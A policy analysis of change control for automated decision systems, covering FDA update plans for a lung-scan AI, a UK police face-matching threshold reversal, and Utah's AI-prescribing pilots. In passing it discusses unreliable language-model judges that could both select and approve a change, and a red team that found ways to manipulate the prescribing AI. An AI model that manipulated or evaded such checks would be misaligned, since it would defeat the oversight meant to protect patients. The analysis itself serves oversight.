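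Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, supplied the number in July 2026. One of them is Imvaria's chief executive. They describe a second version of Fibresolve that adds a new model and takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1. Under the plan, the test had to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more in sensitivity or specificity. (The paper dates the plan to Fibresolve's original authorisation, but FDA's records show that it was an addition.)

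| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 cases | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity, all 300 cases | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Sensitivity, 137 cases with thin-slice scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Specificity, 137 cases with thin-slice scans | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Version 2 passed. Sensitivity changed by +3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1, so a 10-point fall was very unlikely. Version 2 found three more patients with IPF and raised three fewer false alarms. The versions disagreed on ten cases and, judging from the totals, version 2 was right in eight of them. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was not statistically significant, but the plan required only evidence that the update was not much worse.

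The 300 cases are weaker evidence than they appear, because 163 of them had scan slices thicker than the 3 mm maximum on Fibresolve's label. Among the 137 that match the label, version 2 found one more patient and raised two fewer false alarms. Its specificity on such scans could be as low as 76%.

These are also the 300 cases that FDA had criticised as old. Testing both versions on the same patients is a fair comparison, because any difference must come from the software. But this test cannot show how either version performs on modern scans, and Imvaria could release the update without finding out. Finding out depends on the study that FDA required after release.

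### Small losses that add up

A series of updates could each pass and together make a device much worse. Fibresolve's public summary describes comparisons with "the prior version". If a company compared each new version only with the last one, three updates that each lost 4 points of sensitivity could all pass a 10-point margin, and the device would have lost 12 points. If a device that finds 41% of patients lost even 10 points, it would miss about a quarter of those it now finds.

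The impact assessment is meant to guard against this by considering the combined effect of all the planned changes, but the manufacturer writes it before any of them exist and can only predict that effect. A fixed minimum is more dependable. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also tested version 2 against minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. To show at the usual 5% significance level that sensitivity exceeded 30%, version 2 had to find at least 33 of the 83 patients with IPF. Version 1 had found 34, so version 2 could find only one fewer, a much smaller drop than one would expect from the 10-point margin. The minimum also stays the same when a new version replaces an old one. Comparing every update with the launch version, as Ferrario and Hatherley propose for notices to users, would have a similar effect.

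If a competitor seeks clearance by showing that its product is equivalent to a device with a plan, section 515C also requires it to compare its product with the version of that device that FDA authorised before any planned changes. Otherwise, losses could accumulate from one product to the next.

FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans does not cover changes that do not require a submission. The manufacturer must document these changes under its quality system, but no plan limits their combined effect.

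### Monitoring after release

A plan requires testing before an update is released, but the device may still get worse afterwards. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after release, argues that FDA's adverse event database cannot capture gradual decline, because it is not an event that anyone has to report. If the invented X-ray software's sensitivity fell from 95% to 90%, doctors would still see only an occasional missed case, and no single miss would reveal the trend. By June 2026 FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning.

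Recalls suggest that faults often emerge early. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports on a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Passing FDA's review is therefore weak assurance about the first year of use, and a plan relies on a single review for years. The figures do not separate devices with plans from those without, so they do not show whether plans make recalls more or less likely.

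FDA has some answers to this concern. The modification protocol should contain a monitoring plan, and section 515C allows FDA to require notice when a changed device does not work as intended. FDA officials quoted in Paulsen's *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (2024) also accept that AI needs monitoring where clinicians use it. On 30 September 2025 FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, as Abram notes in *FDA Continues Focus on AI Fronts*.

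FDA required a study of Fibresolve as a condition of the device's authorisation, and the results must go into the labelling. This is stronger than asking for comments, which does not oblige a manufacturer to measure anything. FDA could attach a similar condition to every plan and require the manufacturer to stop releasing updates if sensitivity falls below a set level. Hospitals would have to help, since measuring sensitivity requires patients' final diagnoses, which may arrive months after the scan. In the Fibresolve cases, the median wait was 213 days.

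### Changes at FDA in 2026

A new quality regulation took effect on 2 February 2026 and brought FDA's requirements closer to the international standard ISO 13485. FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, and manufacturers still have to document planned changes in their quality systems.

FDA is also extending its guidance on plans to devices that don't use AI. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists final guidance on plans for all medical devices among the agency's highest priorities. In the draft, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), FDA says it may revise the AI guidance to match the final version.

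It is harder to see how plans could work for generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a yes-or-no finding. Lenz (2026) reports in *Regulating a Moving Target* that on 18 August 2026 FDA released a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions on risk, evaluation before release, monitoring afterwards and AI agents. On its page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, FDA states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Comments closed on 19 October.

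A sensitivity test is hard to apply to a system that writes free text, so developers sometimes use a second language model as a judge to score the first one's answers. If the judge is unreliable, a plan's pass mark means little. The Wilson bound accounts for chance in the choice of test cases, but it would not reveal that a judge had wrongly marked 5% of bad answers as good.

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that FDA's guidance on plans sets no standard for validating such judges. The discussion paper suggests that manufacturers could test modified devices again on a benchmark, and includes a question about how to evaluate a machine that supervises another, but it does not specify what evidence a manufacturer needs for a change that a judge selected. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of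 each such change under the plan's modification protocol. This would slow updates, but without it the same judge could both choose a change and approve it.

### Few plans and little public detail

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices (5.4%) that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices (16.7%) authorised in 2024. More than half of these were in radiology.

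The two counts are hard to reconcile. If 28 of the 43 plans date from 2024, only 15 date from 2023 and 2025 combined, even though FDA finalised its guidance at the end of 2024. The studies may have used different lists of devices or different definitions of a plan. By either count, most manufacturers of AI devices still don't have a plan.

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified. One barrier may be that a plan covers only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects to similar plans being considered in the EU because makers of innovative AI often cannot predict what they will want to change. A looser plan would not solve the problem, because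 FDA cannot judge the test for a change that nobody has described.

Dabek and colleagues also checked what the public can learn about the plans. Of the 43, 90% had a public list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. These figures show whether each element was present, not whether it was specific. Fibresolve's public summary lists the permitted changes, outlines the protocol and assesses the impact, but it omits how doctors will learn of an update. It also omits the margin and the number of test cases, so a hospital could not use it to work out how much worse the next version might be.

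Paulsen and colleagues recommend that public summaries include the performance requirements an update must meet. These requirements reveal little about how a model works. Manufacturers have a fair reason to withhold training methods, since those details could help competitors and FDA reviewers see the full plan anyway. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues published Fibresolve's 10-point margin while keeping the model's full architecture and training procedure proprietary. Whenever FDA authorises a plan, it could require the manufacturer to publish the margin, so that hospitals know it before an update reaches them.

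## A British police face-matching threshold, raised and then lowered

Under an FDA change control plan, a manufacturer must meet pass marks that FDA has reviewed. British police chiefs faced no such outside check in September 2024, when they learned that their national face-matching system was biased and decided to raise its threshold. They reversed the decision a month later, and the public heard about it only in December 2025.

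### How a search works

The Police National Database pools records from forces across the UK. It went live in 2011, after an inquiry into the murder of two schoolgirls called for a national intelligence system, and added face matching in 2013. Police can search about 19 million custody photos, which are photos of people they have detained, and run around 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, gives these figures in its *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system.

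An officer starts with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person from a source such as CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. Face-matching software turns each face into a numerical template and calculates a similarity score between templates, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. The police software, made by Cognitec, ranks the custody photos by score and returns the closest ones. If police have set a threshold, the software leaves out every photo that scores below it, so the officer may see no faces at all.

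A trained operator compares the returned photos with the probe image by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. Police treat the result as intelligence, so it can start a line of enquiry but cannot prove who someone is.

A higher threshold returns fewer incorrect matches but misses more correct ones. Everyone incorrectly matched is already in the database, which Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* includes large numbers of people who were never charged.

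### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, which reported the design and results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory used photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some were in the style of custody photos, and the others were selfies or came from phones and ordinary cameras. The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

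In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's own custody-style photo was in the test database. With no threshold, the software ranked that photo first in all but three searches. In another 3,914 searches, the laboratory left the volunteer's photo out, so any face that scored above the threshold was a false positive.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | Black subjects | Asian subjects | White subjects |
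|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 51.0% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

The laboratory compared false positives between groups at a threshold of 0.80, where the differences were large enough to analyse. Of every 10,000 searches for Black people who are not in the database, about 550 would return at least one wrong person, compared with 400 for Asian people and 4 for white people. The false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. People under 42 also had higher rates than older people.

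These percentages come from the laboratory's full report. In its summary of the report, the Home Office omits them and acknowledges only that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software is more likely to wrongly return people from some groups.

The figures are less precise than they look. For white subjects, the standard error is as large as the rate itself, which is about what a single false positive would produce. For Black subjects, the 95% range is roughly 2.6% to 8.4%, so the 550 could be from 260 to 840. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between the groups, but the exact ratio is quite uncertain.

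Real searches also differ from the test. The volunteers' faces were in focus and fully visible, unlike many on CCTV. The police database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so a probe image could resemble many more strangers. At the same threshold, police searches would probably produce more false positives than the laboratory test did.

Who is wrongly matched depends partly on whom the police are looking for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if the probe images had the same demographic mix as police arrests. Black women accounted for about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the top-ranked false positives at a threshold of 0.70, while White men accounted for 69% of the arrests and 29% of the false positives. If every group appeared equally often in the probe images, Black women's share of the false positives would be 37%.

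Raising the threshold reduces false positives for every group, but the laboratory found that it also increases the relative imbalance between groups. The ratio of the groups' false positive rates is therefore a poor guide to the fairest setting. At 0.85, 0.6% of searches for Black subjects returned a wrong person, while the rate for white subjects rounded to zero. That makes the ratio very large, but far fewer Black people would come under suspicion than at 0.80.

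### One month at a higher threshold

Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes the reversal, drawing on internal police documents. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that a National Physical Laboratory review had found the system more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold.

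According to the council's documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and gender. But the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the decision the following month.

At the higher threshold, 4,200 fewer of every 10,000 searches returned a face for an officer to consider. Wilding and Boffey do not report how many of those 4,200 searches had included the right person at the lower threshold, which one would need to know to judge the trade-off.

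In the laboratory test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced the rate of correct matches by only about 7 percentage points. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the results police lost were false matches. But a blurred image can also lower the score of a correct match, so police may have lost more good leads than the laboratory test suggests.

Evidence from Scotland suggests that most of the lost results were false leads. About 2% of Police Scotland's searches in 2023–24 produced a positive match, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. At that rate, 10,000 searches would yield about 200 positive matches, so at least 4,000 of the 4,200 lost results would have been false leads. Other forces may have a higher success rate, perhaps because they search better images. The council could settle this by publishing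 how many matches operators confirmed before, during and after the month in question.

The police could also have considered a threshold between the two they tried. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 cut false positives from 2.7% to 0.2%, while the share of searches that found the right person fell from 99.0% to 97.4%. Police would have had to test an intermediate setting on their own images, where the increase in missed matches could be larger than in the laboratory.

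The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the system was using. The Home Office's summary puts the success rate at the police's operational setting at "over 99%" when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's table, the software reached 99.0% at 0.80 and exceeded it only at lower thresholds. The police setting may therefore be near 0.80 or below it, but outsiders cannot tell which row of the table applies. If the setting were 0.75, the laboratory's false positive rate for Black subjects would be 23.7%, more than four times the figure that newspapers and campaigners usually quote.

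### The case for the lower setting

Police use these searches to look for people suspected of rape and murder, and a missed match can leave a dangerous person free. The Home Office says a search can also identify someone who is missing or dead when other methods would not work. Forces said that, with the higher threshold, "a once effective tactic" now "returned results of limited benefit".

The higher threshold also produces unequal results across racial groups. At 0.90, the software found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian subjects, 91.3% for white subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. A police force that adopted it would miss more of the people it was looking for, and would miss Black subjects at the highest rate.

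The police and the Home Office rely mainly on human review. If an operator rejects a wrong face, the mistake takes up a few minutes and the person in the photo never hears of it. After the tests, police reissued their training and guidance to remind operators of these checks. According to the council's documents, by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database.

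That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it depends on forces recognising and reporting their own mistakes and leaves out anyone police questioned and let go. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, says officers detained him in London for 30 minutes after a live camera system misidentified him. They did not arrest him, so a count of wrongful arrests would not include his case.

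The laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't show how many false positives an operator would catch. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face matching, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

### How officers used the results

The Home Office asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the system. The inspectorate published its findings in November 2026. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises them in *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Police carried out 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match for officers to check.

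Inspectors found that in some cases officers relied too heavily on a possible match and did not check it sufficiently. This contradicts what the Home Office told Wilding and Boffey, which was that nothing further happens until trained officers have carefully reviewed the results. The finding gives no rate, so it does not show that human review usually fails.

A rate would be hard to calculate because police did not always log their use of the system. Someone could become a suspect without any record of why, which would make the decision hard to challenge. Forces had also kept custody photos that they should have deleted, and the people in those photos can be falsely matched.

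Police could test human review as a lender could, by planting errors. They would add photos of people known to be innocent to some operators' results. If operators rejected nearly all of these photos, the case for a lower threshold would be much stronger. The test should include faces from each ethnic group, because good results for white faces would not show that operators correct the software's bias.

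The 74% figure is higher than the 56% the council recorded before raising the threshold in 2024. The two figures may cover different sets of searches, so the difference does not prove that anyone has lowered the threshold further.

Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that in 2025 the same inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" face matching and to check images against the database before closing an investigation. More searches produce more false positives at any given threshold, and more work for reviewers.

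### Duties without a notice requirement

Two general duties applied to the threshold. One, the Public Sector Equality Duty, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to equality when they carry out their functions. It governs how an authority reaches a decision and sets no maximum false positive rate. A body that seriously considered the bias and still chose the lower threshold could argue that it had complied. A court would have to decide whether the council gave the matter enough thought in October 2024. The duty did not require the council to tell a regulator what it had chosen.

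Data protection law applies because custody photos and face templates are personal data. It requires police to assess high-risk uses of such data in advance and to consult the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), if a high risk would remain despite their safeguards. Police make that assessment themselves, so they can conclude that they need not consult the ICO if they consider human review an adequate safeguard. Lowering the threshold does not automatically require them to revisit that conclusion.

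The ICO learned of the bias in late November 2025, about fourteen months after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity but did not accuse anyone of breaking a duty to notify.

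Five public bodies had some part in overseeing police face matching, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. They were the ICO, the police inspectorate, the equality regulator, the police complaints body and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner. None of them had to approve a new threshold. The commissioner's biometrics role had been vacant for almost a year when William Webster took it up in November 2025.

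The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner notes that no UK primary legislation deals specifically with searches of facial images. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) agrees that the current framework fails to assure the public that police follow "sufficiently clear and accessible standards". It adds that the framework gives police too little confidence to use the technology where they should. A published threshold with a set procedure for changing it would help with both problems, since officers would know what the law allowed.

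In its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026), the ICO said it wants data protection law to "remain central" to any new rules. It has also begun auditing forces' compliance, including database searches by Leicestershire Police (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). In August 2026 it published its wider findings, with 107 recommendations to five forces, some of them on checks for accuracy and bias (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). Compliance was worse for searches of stored images than for live cameras (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026). Such audits can uncover poor practice, but they may take place long after someone has changed a threshold.

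### Live cameras and published thresholds

Live face matching, unlike a database search, uses cameras to scan people in a public place and software to compare them with a watchlist of people the police want to find. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that several forces publish the threshold for these systems.

| System | Published threshold | What is public about changes |
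|---|---|---|
| Police National Database | None | The council raised it in September 2024 and reversed the decision a month later |
| Metropolitan Police, live | 0.64 | The minimum was 0.6 before July 2024 |
| South Wales Police, live | 0.64 | Police may lower it only "with a full rationale" in an application |
| Essex Police, live | 55 | In use since August 2024, with a published explanation |

The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores from different software are not comparable, so 0.64 on a live camera is not necessarily looser than 0.80 on the database. The Metropolitan Police cites laboratory tests that found its system accurate and balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds it uses. Because the 0.64 figure is published, outsiders can check whether those tests cover it. Nobody outside the police and the Home Office can do the same for the national database.

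South Wales goes further by requiring a reason before anyone lowers the threshold. This basic form of change control leaves a document that a court or regulator could later ask to see, but it does not give the public advance notice or require an outside body to agree. The MP Dawn Butler pointed out in late 2024 that police forces can lower their live thresholds without a judge's involvement. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, says that police in England and Wales are "marking their own homework" on accuracy.

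Unlike the national council, Essex Police responded to possible bias by pausing its live cameras. It had commissioned two independent studies, which reached conflicting conclusions, and it used the pause to work with the supplier on the software and revise its own procedures. A national database that detectives use every day is harder to pause, but the council could have kept the setting that it already knew greatly reduced the bias while it investigated how many good leads the forces were losing.

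### The planned law and the replacement software

In December 2025 the government began consulting on new rules for police face matching. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposed a single oversight body and testing protocols to guard against bias. The government confirmed the main elements on 4 November 2026. It intends to legislate for "specific powers and obligations" for the police and other public bodies that use the technology, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026).

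The Home Office's accompanying announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), promises rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The government would also write a legally binding code of practice in consultation with the watchdog.

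The announcement does not mention match thresholds, so it leaves open whether police would have to publish them, who could change them and whether the watchdog would be told of a change beforehand. Without rules on these points, an independent test has limited use, because police could test the software at one setting and use it at another.

The code of practice could fill this gap by requiring police to publish the threshold with the test results for that setting, and to give the watchdog their reasons before lowering it. The Metropolitan and South Wales forces already publish their thresholds, and a suspect caught on CCTV has little control over how closely the image resembles an old custody photo. Both facts weaken the objection police might raise that a criminal could exploit a published number.

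In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster welcomed the plans but asked how national technical standards would emerge, who would decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He also asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the law and which it would leave to the code. As of 17 November, the government had not yet laid the Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

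The government is also replacing the software. In December 2025 it expected to begin operational tests of a new algorithm, from the company Idemia, early in 2026. The November announcement says that forces will be able to roll it out "from next year", so it is not yet in general use.

The announcement describes the new software as "without bias". A second Home Office *Summary* (2025), on the tests of the Idemia algorithm, makes the narrower claim that at some settings it is highly accurate and shows no significant demographic variation. In the laboratory's test, the old software also showed no statistically significant differences between groups in false positives at a threshold of 0.85, and it produced no false positives at 0.90.

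The benefit of the new software therefore depends on the threshold that police choose and keep. The Home Office plans to recommend settings based on the laboratory's evidence and to monitor the results. Police can then consider national changes to the settings "as a matter of operational policy", according to the same summary. If forces complain that the new system gives them too few leads, police chiefs could lower the threshold, as they did in 2024, unless the new law or the code of practice prevents it.

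## AI prescribing in Utah, with human review reduced in stages

Utah publishes the contracts under which companies may let AI prescribe medicines, whereas British police chiefs changed their face-matching threshold without telling the public. The Utah contracts set out how many prescriptions doctors must check before they may check fewer. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, mostly for chronic conditions. In October 2026 another company, Nolla Health, announced that the state had permitted its AI to issue new prescriptions for acne.

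### Suspending a rule by contract

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it make "regulatory mitigation" agreements, in which the state relaxes or sets aside a rule for one company and one product, partly to learn whether the rule needs changing. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement. In medicine, that agency is usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The first term can last up to 12 months, and the office may grant up to two one-year extensions.

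Doctronic's contract is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. In it, the division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting AI renew prescriptions without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the terms. Laws the agreement does not mention still apply.

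In return, Doctronic must follow its own safety plan, which is part of the contract, and report to the office every month. The reports cover how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with it, complaints, and any harm the company learns of. The office's director can amend the safety plan in writing after consulting the division. The office can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason, after which the ordinary rule applies again.

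### Two pilots and their stages

Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a treatment or change a dose. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the original list at 191 drugs. The list included blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances. The office has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, which treats headaches.

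A patient first proves their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The software matches the names and checks a prescription network for a more recent prescription. The patient then answers questions about how well the drug is working, side effects, other medicines, allergies, laboratory tests and recent illness. If the software finds a newer prescription with a different dose, or the patient's answers conflict, it refers the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI.

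Nolla's AI has a harder task because it must diagnose the patient before choosing a treatment, but its scope is much narrower. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the service is for adults, offers only treatments applied to the skin and does not cover severe acne. The AI uses facial photos and structured clinical data, and can choose only pre-approved treatments. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

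Both companies reduce human review in three stages. Nolla's are described in Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| A doctor reviews a sample afterwards | 5–10% each month | A sample each week |

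(ASCO AI in Oncology gives 500 patients for Nolla's second stage alone, which would make 600 in all.)

### Who answers for a mistake

Patients can still sue. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm in its terms of service, which the office reviews before launch. The office also states in its FAQ that companies must carry insurance for malpractice claims involving AI or set aside their own money to cover them. The main terms of Doctronic's 2025 agreement do not mention insurance, so the requirement for that pilot must come from a later change or another document.

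Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, whom the office calls an "accountable practitioner". The office says the agreements leave doctors' licensing standards unchanged, but Doctronic's agreement suggests otherwise. In it, the division that licenses doctors promises not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is to be the named prescriber, and who has no direct contact with the patient. Once the AI sends renewals out by itself, a patient could still sue that doctor, but the division has agreed not to discipline them for serving as the named prescriber.

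### What would stop the next stage

According to the office, an AI tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical rate of agreement with the doctors who check it, as well as the required number of patients, and a missed benchmark "stops the advance". A company can propose its own benchmarks, but the office and the regulating agency must approve them. The office also decides whether Doctronic moves from the first phase to the second.

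Doctronic's agreement lists the measures for this decision but no pass marks. In the first phase, the measures are the share of eligible requests that the AI approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Unless the office has set a figure elsewhere, it could let the pilot advance whether doctors agreed with the AI 99% of the time or 90%, and nobody could use Doctronic's agreement to show that the decision was wrong. ASCO AI in Oncology's account of Nolla's stages gives patient numbers but no pass mark either.

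Even with a pass mark, agreement is a weak test of safety. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. At 96%, doctors would disagree with the AI in about four of the first 100 cases. The agreement rate would be the same whether all four disagreements were over the choice of cream, which would do little harm, or one was over a skin cancer that the AI took for acne. A hundred cases also give only a rough estimate of the agreement rate. If doctors agreed with the AI in 96 of them, the lower 95% confidence bound, by the Wilson method, would be about 90%.

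The AI's approval rate is a worse measure because it rises when the AI approves requests it should have referred to a doctor.

A better rule would set a minimum rate at which Doctronic must agree with doctors and a separate limit on serious errors. Doctronic already grades its disagreements with doctors by medical risk, so its agreement with Utah could require a group of drugs to return to full human review after a single disagreement above a stated grade.

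Zaid Fadul, one of the doctors overseeing Nolla's pilot, is also the company's chief medical adviser. This does not show that the team's reviews are lenient, but the results would be more convincing if an independent doctor rechecked some of the cases without seeing the first verdict. The office says that it verifies the key figures in companies' reports and that outside evaluators will vet new proposals.

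### What a clean run can prove

Suppose doctors review n prescriptions and find no serious error. The highest error rate p that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Prescriptions with no serious error | The true error rate could still be | Chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 | Chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 10,000 |
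|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, end of first stage) | 3.0% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 250 (Doctronic, end of first stage) | 1.2% | 22.1% | 2.5% |
| 500 (Nolla, end of second stage) | 0.6% | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, end of second stage) | 0.24% | 71.4% | 11.8% |

Nolla's AI could therefore have a perfect record when it begins issuing prescriptions by itself, even if its true rate of serious error is one in 34. This is a good reason for the second stage, in which a doctor reviews the prescriptions daily and may be able to stop a wrong treatment early.

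Even 500 clean cases would provide almost no evidence about a harm that affects one patient in 10,000. It would take about 30,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. A state might reasonably accept that uncertainty for acne creams, which seldom do lasting damage, but it is harder to accept for blood thinners, since a wrong renewal can cause a fatal bleed.

The office has made one helpful change to the threshold for leaving the first phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. It now needs 250 within each group of drugs before that group can advance. If the groups match the classes in the agreement's drug list, a good record on allergy tablets no longer counts towards blood thinners. But the list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and rivaroxaban, which are much stronger blood thinners, so aspirin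 renewals could make up most of that group's 250. The office announced the new rule in its FAQ without giving a date or a reason.

The figures in the table also assume that doctors notice every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 500 cases is compatible with an error rate of 1.2%. Some errors are hard for any reviewer to notice. If a patient forgets to mention another medicine, a doctor who reads the AI's record of the conversation will not know about it either. A side effect may not appear until weeks after the review.

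Another assumption is that the AI stays the same. Doctronic's safety plan provides for regular updates and for training the AI on patients' outcomes. If the company retrained the AI after 200 patients, the first 200 results would be evidence about an older version. The agreement does not require the count to restart. It also does not list the permitted updates and their tests, as an FDA change control plan would.

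Reviewing only a sample of renewals makes errors slower to find. Suppose Doctronic's AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and ten contain a serious error. A doctor who reviews a random 5% has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten, and one who reviews 10% has about a 65% chance. If errors continue at this rate, the doctor will very probably see one within six months, but no doctor will have looked at most of the affected patients' renewals.

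### Results so far

About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated none of the disagreements between its AI and the doctors above "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside red team found possible ways to manipulate the system, though the office judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

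The update does not give the number of prescriptions behind these results, so readers cannot calculate the highest error rate consistent with them. Doctors were still approving every renewal at that point, so the results describe the AI with a doctor in control. An error that a doctor corrected in time would not have become an incident. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience, support in several languages and more thorough medical histories.

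Doctronic's application also cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. One of the study's authors is Matt Pavelle, the company's chief executive. The study also tested decisions about how to treat new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

### Objections from doctors and lawyers

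The main argument for the pilots is access to care. Doctronic points out that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that patients who run out of medicine can become seriously ill. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. That figure covers people who stop for any reason, so it does not show how many deaths easier renewals would prevent.

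On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

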